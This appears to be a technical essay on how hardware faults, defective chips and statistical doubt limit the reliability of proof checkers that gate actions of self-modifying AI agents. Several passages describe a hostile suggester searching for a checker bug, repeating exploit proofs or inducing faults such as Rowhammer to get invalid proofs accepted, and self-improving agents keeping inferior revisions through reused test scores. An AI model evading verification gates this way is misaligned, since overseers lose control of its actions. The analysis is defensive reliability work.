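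Granville likewise recommends repeating calculations on different computers with different chips and software. He suggests that proof checkers could check each other's output, but they would need a common language. In 2006 the main systems' languages were too different for this. To use two such checkers, a proof-gated agent would have to ask the suggester for two proofs, one for each checker, or use a translator. A faulty translator could at worst turn a good proof into a bad one, as long as each checker takes its target inequality from the agent rather than from the translator.

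Writing a new checker may be unnecessary, because several established proof checkers already exist. Regehr makes the same point about C compilers, of which there are dozens of independent versions. If all checkers must agree before a proof is accepted, adding even a very buggy one can only cause more false rejections, not more false acceptances, provided that it can't interfere with the others.

A designer with one verified checker could also use CakeML to compile it for both x86-64 and ARM. The two machines would then run different instructions on chips from different manufacturers, with a theorem covering each program. Any mistake in the specification or the target inequality would still affect both.

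Urban (2014) wrote in *Formally verifying "checkers is a draw"*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that a random physical error was very unlikely to make HOL Light certify a fake proof. He added that the chances "get astronomically low when the verification is repeated".

On the figures above, a single hour-long check goes wrong less than once in a million times, which fits the first part of his claim. Two checks on independent chips both go wrong about 7 times in 10 trillion, roughly the chance of tossing 40 heads in a row, so "astronomically low" seems fair. If both checks run on the same chip, they are 1,000 times as likely to both go wrong, assuming their errors are independent. If the chip makes the same error each time, the second check doesn't reduce the risk.

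Urban was writing about large mathematical libraries, which people re-verify from scratch quite often. These people use computers in different places and at different times, so the computers share few causes of failure. A proof-gated agent would probably repeat its checks within seconds on machines in the same building, and a hostile suggester may have chosen the proof to exploit a weakness those machines share. Shared causes would contribute no more than independent failures only if they produced fewer than about one in a million of the checkers' failures.

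## How small a failure probability the evidence can support

In 2013 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post about agents that replace themselves with similar successors. He explained why such an agent might need something like proof. If each replacement has its own independent probability $p$ of going catastrophically wrong, the agent survives $N$ replacements with probability

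$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}.$$

If each replacement carries an independent probability $p$ of catastrophe, and $p$ is one in a billion, an agent that replaces itself a billion times has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. By contrast, theorems proved from the same true axioms don't add a separate risk at each step. Yudkowsky assumed that at least the early replacements would take place in the "highly deterministic environment of a computer chip".

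In the discussion below the post, one participant asked why statistical tests that put the probability of failure below $10^{-100}$ wouldn't be enough. Another answered that they would welcome any method that gave an independent failure probability of $10^{-100}$ per self-modification, provided its assumptions were true. The only way they could see to achieve this was to start with transistors that rarely fail and prove that the whole program still works if any single instruction goes wrong. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone remarked that even a deterministic theorem prover has a failure probability far above $10^{-100}$ on current hardware.

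The remark about hardware is clearly right. Even the earlier estimate of about $4\times10^{-14}$ for a silent error during a single short proof check is more than $10^{86}$ times higher than $10^{-100}$. Tolerating a single fault would not close the gap, because in the earlier example of a million operations that each fail with probability $10^{-12}$, the chance of two or more faults was $5\times10^{-13}$. To get below $10^{-100}$, the program would have to survive any 14 faults. LAPSE's proofs cover only one or two skipped instructions.

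But $10^{-100}$ is also far stricter than such an agent needs. At a failure probability of $10^{-12}$ per replacement, a billion replacements carry a total risk of 0.1 per cent. It would already be useful to know whether anyone can show that a real machine achieves $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-12}$.

### Testing without a failure

Suppose that a machine fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

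$$\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ hours without a failure, a tester can rule out failure rates above $3/n$ per hour with 95 per cent confidence, because a higher rate would produce a failure-free run of that length less than 5 per cent of the time.

A test has to run for three billion machine-hours to support a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the aviation limit for catastrophic failures. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or about four months on a million machines.

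The same formula resolves part of the disagreement over $10^{-100}$. A test only 77 times as long reduces the chance of being misled by a lucky run from 5 per cent to $10^{-100}$. About 23,000 tests without a failure are enough to rule out a failure probability of 1 per cent or more, because $0.99^{23{,}000}$ is below $10^{-100}$. The tester can then be extremely confident, but only that the failure probability is below 1 per cent. To support a failure rate ten times lower at the same confidence, the tester needs ten times as many hours of testing, unless they know something more about the machine.

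Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated similar figures at NASA. If a system has a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the first failure would be expected after more than a million years of testing one copy, or 114 years of testing 10,000. They wrote that the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies. Google now has several million servers, so a four-month test on a million machines is conceivable. Its result would still depend on someone noticing every failure and on the machines being alike.

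A proof checker's failures are unusually easy to notice, because an engineer can give it only proofs with known mistakes and count every acceptance as a failure. The test can also run much faster than normal service. At 1.4 milliseconds per check, one computer can perform about 22 billion checks in a year. If it accepts none of the invalid proofs, the rule supports a false-acceptance probability of about $1.3\times10^{-10}$ per check.

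Faster testing has drawbacks, though. If an agent makes one decision a day, its checker spends nearly all its time waiting in memory, where bits can flip, and a test that runs checks back to back leaves out that waiting. A one-year test also can't show how the chip will behave after ten years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that when computers make huge tests easy to run, the main doubt becomes whether the testing equipment is trustworthy. In a test of the checker, the equipment could fail to record an acceptance.

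The assumption that the machines are alike is harder to defend. An average failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour across a million machines could come from 999,999 machines that never fail and one that fails every 1,000 hours.

The tests must also resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini warned in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. A hostile suggester chooses which proofs to submit, so a checker's clean record on randomly damaged proofs is weak evidence of how it will handle the suggester's proofs.

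### From a clean record to a probability

A 95 per cent confidence bound is not the probability that the next check will fail, which is what an agent needs. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini calculated such a probability with Bayesian statistics, which combines the evidence with what the observer believed beforehand. For an observer who starts with a particular kind of complete ignorance about the failure rate, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

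$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000 hours and about one chance in 1,000 of a failure within the next hour. An observer who wants to claim much more needs strong beliefs from another source. For example, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to claim an even chance of surviving a million essentially has to believe that claim before the test begins.

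Replacing parts as they fail brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. A data centre that removes defective processors probably faces the same problem, because the ones it misses tend to fail rarely.

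An agent may have good reasons to trust its machine without being able to state an exact belief about every possible failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how to calculate the worst conclusion compatible with a partly stated belief. Suppose that an assessor is sure, except for a small doubt $q$, that the probability of failure per check is at most $y$. After $k$ checks without a failure, their result for the next check is approximately

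$$P(\text{failure})\ \le\ y+\frac{q}{e\,k},$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. With $y=10^{-9}$, a doubt of 1 per cent and a million clean checks, the bound is $4.7\times10^{-9}$. Most of it comes from the doubt. In the worst case, the doubtful machine fails about once in a million checks. A much worse machine would probably have failed during the test, and a better one would do less harm.

This is a large improvement on the bound before testing, when the 1 per cent doubt allowed a failure probability of about 1 per cent. But the calculation assumes that every check is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that even small departures from this assumption can matter a great deal. The Alibaba processor does not fit the assumption at all, because it failed a certain test only above 59°C.

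### When the argument may be wrong

Most very small failure probabilities come from a calculation, since testing can't reach them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation really gives the probability of an event on the assumption that the argument is sound. Let $X$ be the event and $A$ the statement that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid\neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

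The calculation gives only $P(X\mid A)$. However small this is, $P(X)$ can't be lower than the last term, which is the chance of a flaw in the argument multiplied by the chance of the event if the argument is flawed.

Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Reason magazine's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports that Ord estimated how often scientific arguments are flawed from the share of articles that leading journals retract, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the safety argument has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the $10^{-40}$ figure adds practically nothing to the total probability of disaster.

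A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so this doesn't make the risk one in 1,000. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects examples from mathematics and finds that wrong proofs of true statements are much more common than wrong proofs of false ones. For the collider, nobody had a good way to estimate $P(X\mid\neg A)$, so we can conclude that $10^{-40}$ was unjustified, but not what the right number was.

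For redundant hardware, that term is often easier to estimate. Under the earlier assumptions about defective chips, a single hour-long check goes wrong with probability $8.2\times10^{-7}$, and checks on two independent chips both go wrong with probability $6.7\times10^{-13}$. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the independence assumption is badly wrong, for example because both chips have the same design bug and make the same mistake. The second check then adds nothing, and the overall probability is

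$$0.999\times6.7\times10^{-13}+0.001\times8.2\times10^{-7}\approx8.2\times10^{-10}.$$

This is about 1,200 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt about independence.

Butler and Finelli show that testing can't confirm that programs fail independently at the very low failure rates that matter here. Suppose that each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two or more fail together at a rate of about $3\times10^{-10}$ per hour. Suppose the true rate of joint failures is $10^{-7}$ per hour, over 300 times higher. A test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. Experiments can refute independence when joint failures are common, as Knight and Leveson's did.

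Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for physical failures in electrically isolated processors, but even there they call it "not provable or testable". Looking for shared causes and removing them is a good reason to lower the doubt from one in 100 to perhaps one in 1,000, but it is hard to see what could justify lowering it to one in a billion.

The transistor argument for $10^{-100}$ has the same weakness in an extreme form. It depends on the claims that faults are independent and that the list of possible faults is complete. Before 2025, the argument would probably have left out the effect that *ColumnDisturb* reported that year. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that such an omission makes the program fail once in a million runs, the probability of failure is at least $10^{-12}$, however many faults the program provably survives.

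### A channel that may be perfect

The claim that a program has no faults can support a very low failure probability without an impossibly long test, because a program with no faults never fails, however often it runs. In the 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini argue that evidence such as a proof mainly supports this claim of perfection, not a particular small failure rate.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) built a mathematical treatment on this idea in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. It grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so its design might have had no faults.

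Call the complex channel $A$ and the simple one $B$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $A$ fails on a randomly chosen demand, and $p_B$ the probability that $B$ is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If $B$ is perfect, the reactor always shuts down when it should. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect $B$, that it fails every time $A$ does. The whole system can then fail only if $A$ fails and $B$ is imperfect, so

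$$P(\text{system fails})\ \le\ p_A\times p_B.$$

Multiplying the two channels' probabilities of failing on a demand would be a mistake, because harder demands tend to defeat both. But $B$'s imperfection is a fixed property of its design, not an event that happens on particular demands. Once $p_A$ is known, learning that $B$ has a fault somewhere doesn't change the chance that $A$ fails on a given demand.

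An assessor has to estimate both numbers, however, and a single misunderstanding could make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term $C$ for common-cause failures and any other link between the assessor's two beliefs:

$$P(\text{system fails})\ \le\ C+p_A\,p_B.$$

With $C=10^{-5}$, $p_A=10^{-3}$ and $p_B=10^{-2}$, the bound is $2\times10^{-5}$. Reducing both $p_A$ and $p_B$ to $10^{-4}$ only halves it, because $C$ remains.

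Littlewood and Rushby also apply the method to a complex system with a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the system breaks a safety rule. A proof-gated agent has a similar structure, with the suggester as the complex system and the checker as the monitor. If the suggester is honest, the designer can multiply the rate of invalid proofs by the probability that the checker's logic is imperfect.

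If the suggester is hostile, $p_A$ and $p_B$ can't be multiplied, because it may search for a bug in the checker and submit a proof that exploits it. The designer should then set $p_A$ to 1, which leaves $p_B$ as the bound. This bound is still valuable because if the checker's logic is perfect, no invalid proof can exploit it, however many attempts the suggester makes. The doubt applies once, to the checker as a whole, and doesn't grow with each self-modification, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from proofs.

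Littlewood and Rushby think that values of $p_B$ from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$ are credible for well-verified software, but the historical record offers limited support for them. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, if $n$ similar projects have all succeeded and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the next one fails is $1/(n+2)$. Justifying $10^{-3}$ this way would take 998 flawless verified checkers, far more than have been built. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* also bases such estimates on the operating record of similar earlier systems. But in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Theorems do sometimes guarantee less than people think, as with CakeML's contradictory premise.

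Even so, perfection is a sensible hypothesis about a checker's logic. The source code of a 400-line kernel either contains a mistake that lets it accept an invalid proof or doesn't, regardless of where or when it runs. A processor's design is similar, and Silver's proof is evidence that its design is perfect with respect to its instruction set. But a particle can upset any physical chip, so the probability that the chip is imperfect is 1, and the product $p_A\times p_B$ is no lower than $p_A$ alone.

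Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware failures out of their model for simplicity, on the ground that engineers understand them better and that they are small compared with design faults. For a proof-gated agent, this depends on how many proofs it checks. The following estimates assume a $10^{-3}$ chance of a flaw in the checker's logic, 100 FIT of soft errors, one defective chip in 1,000 and Google's median error rate for defective processors. They pessimistically count any logic flaw or silent error as a false acceptance:

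| Source of failure | One check | A billion checks | A trillion checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the checker's logic | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| Manufacturing defect | $3\times10^{-13}$ | $3\times10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| Soft error | $4\times10^{-14}$ | $4\times10^{-5}$ | $4\times10^{-2}$ |

A billion checks of 1.4 milliseconds each take 16 days of computing, and a trillion take 44 years. The risk from soft errors keeps growing with use, but the risk from defects stops at $10^{-3}$ however often a defective chip makes errors, because 999 chips in 1,000 have no defects. In this respect a defect is more like a flaw in the logic than a soft error, though a sound chip can deteriorate later.

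*Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the two-channel model to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", which describes a good chip better than "perfect" does.

Adding a second chip would change the table more than using a better chip. If the agent runs the same checker on two chips that fail independently and requires both to accept, soft errors become negligible even over a trillion checks, and defects add at most one in a million to the failure probability. The chance of a flaw in the shared logic stays at $10^{-3}$, and any doubt about whether the chips are independent also remains.

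## Putting hardware failure into the agent's decision rule

The suggester-verifier agent takes any action that its theory proves is at least as good as the fallback, even if the gain is zero. That makes sense if the checker never errs, but if it sometimes does, following the suggester is risky. Designers who can estimate the failure probability can work out how large a gain would justify the risk.

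### Hardware axioms in the Gödel machine

A Gödel machine reasons about its own program, so it needs axioms about the computer that runs the program. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives an example for a processor that keeps its program counter in the first 64 bits of its state $s$. Leaving out the limits on $n$ and $t$, the axiom is

$$s_{1:64}(t)=n\ \wedge\ s_{65}(t)=0\ \Rightarrow\ s_{1:64}(t+1)=n+1.$$

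Under the machine's axiom, if the counter holds $n$ and bit 65 does not indicate a jump, the counter holds $n+1$ one step later, even if a particle strikes the hardware. Anything the machine proves from this axiom is therefore about an ideal processor, as CakeML's theorem is.

On a real chip, a Gödel machine would be more exposed to faults than an agent with a separate proof checker. It builds its proofs with six instructions that Schmidhuber designed to never insert an incorrect theorem, so the finished proof doesn't need to be checked. But if a fault disturbs the instruction that applies an inference rule, a false theorem can enter the proof, and the machine will treat it like any other theorem.

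Another of the six instructions reads part of the machine's memory and adds the contents to the proof as a theorem, for example that four particular bits held 1001 at a certain time. Suppose the machine can deduce from its axioms that these bits held 1001, but a particle has flipped the last one. The instruction then adds the theorem that they held 1000, and the proof contains a contradiction. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove anything, including a target theorem for a disastrous rewrite, even if every inference after the flip were valid.

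In a short section on probabilistic hardware, Schmidhuber suggests a remedy in which the axioms give probabilities for the machine's next state and theorems hold only with some probability. An observation that fails to match a prediction would not contradict it if the prediction's probability was below 1. He thinks this may be the most realistic approach, since "any physical hardware is error-prone", but he does not work out how the machine would track the probabilities as a proof grows.

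Probabilistic axioms would also let the machine account for the value of more reliable hardware. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a hundred-year life proving that it should spend ten of those years building a faster computer. With ideal axioms, it could never prove that greater reliability justified the effort, because in its model the existing computer never fails.

### The boundary-breakdown term

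Fallenstein and Soares put the possibility of failure into the definition of expected utility. Their agent is part of its environment, and they allow for a breakdown of the "Cartesian boundary" between the two, named after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Suppose that action $a$ leaves the agent with a new policy $\pi'$, which it will use after its next observation $o'$. Then

$$EU(o,a)=P'(*)\cdot EU'_*+\sum_{o'\in O}P'(o')\cdot EU'(o',\pi'(o')).$$

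$P'(o')$ is the probability that the next observation is $o'$, and $EU'(o',\pi'(o'))$ is the expected utility of then doing what the new policy prescribes. $P'(*)$ is the probability that the next step is something other than making an observation and carrying out the corresponding action, and $EU'_*$ is the expected utility if that happens. Fallenstein and Soares do not mention hardware at this point, but a crashed processor or a jammed valve fits the description.

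On this reading, the term can block a self-modification that removes spare copies of a stored value. Suppose the present design has an expected utility of 0.9 while the hardware works and 0 after a failure, and fails with probability $10^{-9}$. A successor with a single copy runs faster, which adds $10^{-7}$ to its expected utility while the hardware works, but it fails with probability $10^{-6}$. Its overall expected utility is therefore lower by about $8\times10^{-7}$, so a sound theory cannot prove that the successor is at least as good. The term makes no difference in Fallenstein and Soares's own derivation, because they compare two ways the same successor might act, and the term is equal for both.

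The term covers only what happens after the present decision, so it cannot protect the current check. A faulty checker can accept a false statement about $EU$ however carefully the designers defined $EU$. Schmidhuber's probabilistic axioms have the same weakness, since the processor that combines the probabilities can also make mistakes. A correction for the current check has to come from outside the proof.

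### A margin over the fallback

The following derivation does not come from either paper. It uses Fallenstein and Soares's assumption that utility lies between 0 and 1.

Compare two runs of the same decision, with the same observation, the same suggester and the same luck in the outside world. One run takes place on an ideal machine and the other on a real one. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the real checker accepts the suggester's proof if it is invalid, and $\delta$ the probability that the actuator does something other than what the agent chose. If neither failure occurs, the two runs end in the same way. If either occurs, their utilities differ by at most 1. The probability of at least one failure is no more than $\varepsilon+\delta$, whether or not the failures are independent, so

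$$|EU_{\text{real}}-EU_{\text{ideal}}|\ \le\ \varepsilon+\delta.$$

This leaves out false rejections, which only send the agent back to its fallback. Corrupted observations can do as much harm as a false acceptance, so the designers should count them in $\delta$. If the suggester may try $k$ times per decision, $k\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon$.

The fallback can fail as well, with a probability $\varphi$, and by sheer luck the failure might turn out better than the fallback itself. If the ideal run beats the ideal fallback by $m$, the real run therefore beats the real fallback by at least $m-(\varepsilon+\delta+\varphi)$. So the agent should demand a proof of

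$$EU(o,a)\ \ge\ EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))+m,\qquad m>\varepsilon+\delta+\varphi.$$

Schmidhuber offers two versions of his target theorem, one with ">" and one with "≥". Neither is strict enough for fallible hardware, because a gain of $10^{-30}$ satisfies both.

For the valve, if $\varepsilon=8\times10^{-7}$ (roughly the earlier figure for an hour-long check on a randomly chosen chip) and $\delta=\varphi=10^{-6}$, the margin must exceed $2.8\times10^{-6}$. Opening the valve gains 0.02, about 7,000 times as much, so the rule hardly affects ordinary decisions like this one. It does rule out tiny improvements, such as a code change that gains $10^{-7}$.

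The margin $m$ also limits how often an agent can improve itself. Expected utility cannot rise above 1, so on average an agent can raise it by $m$ at most $1/m$ times, which is about 360,000 times in this example. Yudkowsky's agent replaced itself a billion times. Each replacement could clear the margin only if $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and $\varphi$ were together below $10^{-9}$. An agent with less reliable hardware could still adopt many small changes by bundling them into a single proposal. A thousand changes that each gain $10^{-8}$ would together clear the margin, and the agent would risk a false acceptance only once.

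Requiring a strict improvement causes a logical problem for some agents. A Gödel machine's fallback is to keep searching for proofs. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a machine cannot prove its own theory consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, a future version might accept any action, including the best possible one. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that a proposed action is strictly better than continuing the search. The margin rule therefore suits a fallback such as shutting a valve or running a fixed control program, but not one that still relies on proofs in the same theory.

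Interlocks and mechanical stops reduce the margin the agent needs. If they ensure that no failure can change the utility by more than $L$, the margin only has to exceed $L(\varepsilon+\delta+\varphi)$. With $L=0.05$, the margin required for the valve falls to $1.4\times10^{-7}$.

### When valid proofs are rare

The margin rule assumes that the ideal run gains $m$, but that run gains $m$ only when the suggester supplies a valid proof. Otherwise the ideal run gains nothing, while the real run still risks a false acceptance.

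Suppose that the problems are so hard, or the suggester so poor, that only one proposal in a million carries a valid proof. Out of a trillion proposals, a million are valid, and the checker accepts them. At $\varepsilon=8\times10^{-7}$, it also accepts about 800,000 of the invalid ones. Nearly half of all accepted proofs (44 per cent) are then false, although the checker wrongly accepts fewer than one invalid proof in a million. If $v$ is the share of proposals with valid proofs, the share of accepted proofs that are false is

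$$\frac{(1-v)\,\varepsilon}{v+(1-v)\,\varepsilon}.$$

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language models that train on solutions accepted by an imperfect verifier.

The valve's margin of 0.02 looked ample before, but here it is far too small. For every valid proof the agent accepts, it gains 0.02 and also makes an average of 0.8 false acceptances, each of which can cost 0.90. It would do better to ignore the suggester. To come out ahead, it needs

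$$m\ >\ \delta+\varphi+\varepsilon\,\frac{1-v}{v}.$$

The last term is the odds that an accepted proof is false, which are 0.8 in this example. The simpler rule, $m>\varepsilon+\delta+\varphi$, is enough only if at least half of the proofs are valid.

A better suggester or a second check can reduce the share of accepted proofs that are false. The table gives this share for two versions of the second check, one where the two chips fail independently and one where 1 per cent of each chip's failures have a cause that affects both.

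| Proposals with valid proofs | One check | Two chips, some shared causes | Two independent chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 4 in 9 | 1 in 126 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 125 million | 1 in 1.6 trillion |

Even if some causes of failure affected both chips, adding a second chip would make accepting worthwhile in the valve example. The agent would make about 0.008 false acceptances for every valid one, so it would lose at most 0.0072 and gain 0.02.

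Letting the suggester try again until something passes does not help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses systems that generate many candidate answers and submit one that a verifier accepts. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that the submitted answer is correct rises towards a ceiling equal to the share of accepted answers that are correct. With one check and one valid proof in a million, that ceiling is 5 in 9. Iyengar also reports that a language model given many attempts at a set of maths problems produced at least one correct answer for 98 per cent of them, but its most common answer was right only about 43 per cent of the time.

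A long run of rejections should also make the agent more suspicious of the acceptance that ends it, because it suggests that valid proofs for this problem are rare or don't exist. Rao and colleagues asked human experts to re-examine maths solutions that a verifier had passed. The share that were wrong was 28 per cent when the model had needed two attempts, 35 per cent for three or four, and 49 per cent for five to eight. Their verifier was far weaker than a proof checker, but the same reasoning applies to both. An agent could require an extra check once the suggester has failed a certain number of times.

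Extra checks have limits too. Iyengar shows that taking a majority vote over repeated checks can lower the share of accepted answers that are correct, if most checks make the same mistake. On one set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Requiring every checker to accept an answer avoids this problem.

### When a search chooses the checker's inputs

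So far $\varepsilon$ has been a fixed number, but it is really an average over the invalid proofs that the suggester submits:

$$\varepsilon=\sum_x P(x)\,\varepsilon(x).$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that an invalid proof from the suggester is $x$, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the probability that the checker accepts $x$. The checker and its hardware determine $\varepsilon(x)$, but the suggester determines $P(x)$.

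Suppose a defective chip always accepts the same one in a billion invalid proofs and rejects the rest. A suggester that makes random mistakes gets an invalid proof accepted once in a billion tries, so tests with random invalid proofs would put $\varepsilon$ at $10^{-9}$. A suggester that searches for a weakness needs to find only one of these proofs. It can then submit that proof, or close variants of it, repeatedly, and $\varepsilon$ rises towards 1. The only bound that holds against every suggester is the largest value of $\varepsilon(x)$. Soft errors are harder to exploit because they don't recur, unless the suggester can cause them, as with Rowhammer.

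This can happen even when the suggester isn't hostile, because any search that keeps and builds on what the checker accepts will tend to collect the checker's mistakes along with the valid proofs. Iyengar found on three sets of programming problems that tests wrongly pass a larger share of the bad programs when a more capable model writes the programs. A better suggester may therefore raise $\varepsilon$ as well as $v$, and then the lower rows of the table are too optimistic.

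Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, studied a related problem in AI agents that revise their own prompts, tools and workflows. The simplest rule keeps any revision that scores higher on a fixed set of test tasks. In their experiments, on average 46 per cent of the revisions this rule accepted were inferior, partly because later proposals drew on earlier results from the same tasks. Their method requires stronger evidence, and stronger still whenever it reuses a task, which reduced the share to 2.8 per cent. But its guarantee assumes an upper limit on how much reuse inflates the scores, and someone has to justify that limit separately. A designer who wants to bound $\varepsilon$ against a search also has to justify a limit of this kind.

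The agent could make the search harder by drawing two checkers at random from a pool of machines for each proof, so that a proof tailored to one chip's defect would usually be checked on at least one chip without it. It could also rewrite each proof in a randomly chosen equivalent form before checking it, which gives the suggester less control over the exact bits the processor handles. Neither measure helps if every machine has the same flaw and the rewritten proof can still trigger it.

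A false acceptance can also raise the rate of later ones. *NOVA* (2026), an analysis of AI systems that build on their own accepted results, describes how invalid results enter the stored collection and influence what the system generates next. Suppose a proof-gated agent saves accepted theorems as lemmas to shorten later proofs. If a lemma is false, later proofs that use it will pass even on perfect hardware. The agent should therefore recheck a lemma on another machine before relying on it, especially if many proofs will use it.

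### Doubts about the estimate itself

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical evidence that a change is an improvement. In one version, the $k$-th attempt may wrongly succeed with probability at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)}.$$

These allowances add up to $\alpha$, so the probability of ever accepting a change that does not help is at most $\alpha$, however long the machine runs. A proof-gated agent could limit its false acceptances in the same way, by using more checks as $k$ grows. But Wu and colleagues assume that the parts of the system that evaluate changes and track the allowances run correctly, and those parts run on hardware too. An agent that calculates its own $\varepsilon$ has to correct for errors in that calculation, then for errors in the correction, and so on.

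David Hume described the same regress in human reasoning in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). The rules of mathematics are certain, he wrote, but people make mistakes when applying them, so "all knowledge degenerates into probability". He observed that a mathematician becomes more confident each time he rechecks a proof, and more still when his friends approve it. Merchants likewise set up their accounts so that errors show, rather than relying on the accountant's skill. These practices resemble the remedies for unreliable hardware.

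But Hume argued that these judgements of reliability are fallible too. Each one needs a further judgement, and each new doubt weakens the original belief, "till at last there remain nothing of the original probability".

One reply is that infinitely many doubts can leave a great deal standing, provided that they shrink fast enough. If the successive doubts are $d_1,d_2,\dots$ and each multiplies the original probability by $1-d_k$, then

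$$(1-d_1)(1-d_2)(1-d_3)\cdots\ \ge\ 1-(d_1+d_2+d_3+\cdots).$$

If the doubts shrink like Wu and colleagues' allowances and total 1 per cent, at least 99 per cent of the original probability remains. But if every doubt is at least one in a billion, the remaining probability approaches zero as the doubts accumulate.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, credit versions of this reply to Charles Sanders Peirce, W. V. O. Quine and others. They agree that the mathematics is right but consider it irrelevant as a criticism of Hume, who gives no sign of assuming that the doubts shrink. The mathematics does matter to an agent's designers, but they would have to show that the doubts shrink.

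Atkinson and Peijnenburg's stronger objection is that Hume should not have been multiplying at all. A belief can be true even if the reasoning behind it was faulty. Their example is a mathematician who adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. Two mistakes might have cancelled out. Let $A$ be the claim that the sum is right and $B$ a favourable judgement of his reliability. The calculation then needs a second term for the case where $B$ is false, as in Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments.

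Atkinson and Peijnenburg set $P(A\mid B)$ to 0.9 and $P(A\mid\neg B)$ to 0.5. They use the same values when the mathematician doubts $B$, then doubts his doubt about $B$, and so on. His confidence in the sum falls from 0.9 to 0.86, then to 0.844, and approaches $5/6$, or about 0.833. Each new doubt lowers it by 40 per cent as much as the one before. With some other values, the probability rises as the doubts accumulate.

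For the agent, suppose that the checker falsely accepts an invalid proof with probability $8\times10^{-7}$ if the designers' estimate is sound. They allow one chance in 1,000 that it is badly wrong, in which case the probability is also 1 in 1,000. That adds $10^{-6}$. Perhaps they have been too generous to themselves, so they allow one chance in 1,000 that the risk of a bad estimate is really 1 in 10. That adds

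$$10^{-3}\times10^{-1}\times10^{-3}=10^{-7}.$$

If the designers continue in the same way, each further level adds a tenth as much as the one before. The infinite series brings $\varepsilon$ to about $1.9\times10^{-6}$, a little over twice the first estimate. Most of the increase comes from the first doubt, so the designers would gain more by investigating it than by adding levels.

This series converges because of the numbers chosen for it, but $P(A)$ must lie between the two conditional probabilities whatever the value of $P(B)$. If the agent's designers are right that $\varepsilon$ is at most 1 in 1,000 even when their estimate is badly wrong, no amount of doubt about the estimate can push $\varepsilon$ above that. A mechanical stop on the valve is useful in the same way, because it limits the damage whatever the true value of $\varepsilon$.

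The risk that a computer miscalculates $\varepsilon$ is a small part of the problem. Engineers can do the calculation in advance on several other machines and store the resulting margin in the target inequality, with an error-correcting code. Even on a single randomly chosen chip, at the rates used earlier, a defect would corrupt a millisecond-long calculation only about once in several trillion runs. The failure rates themselves, the independence of the chips and the behaviour of the suggester are much more uncertain, and repeating the calculation doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

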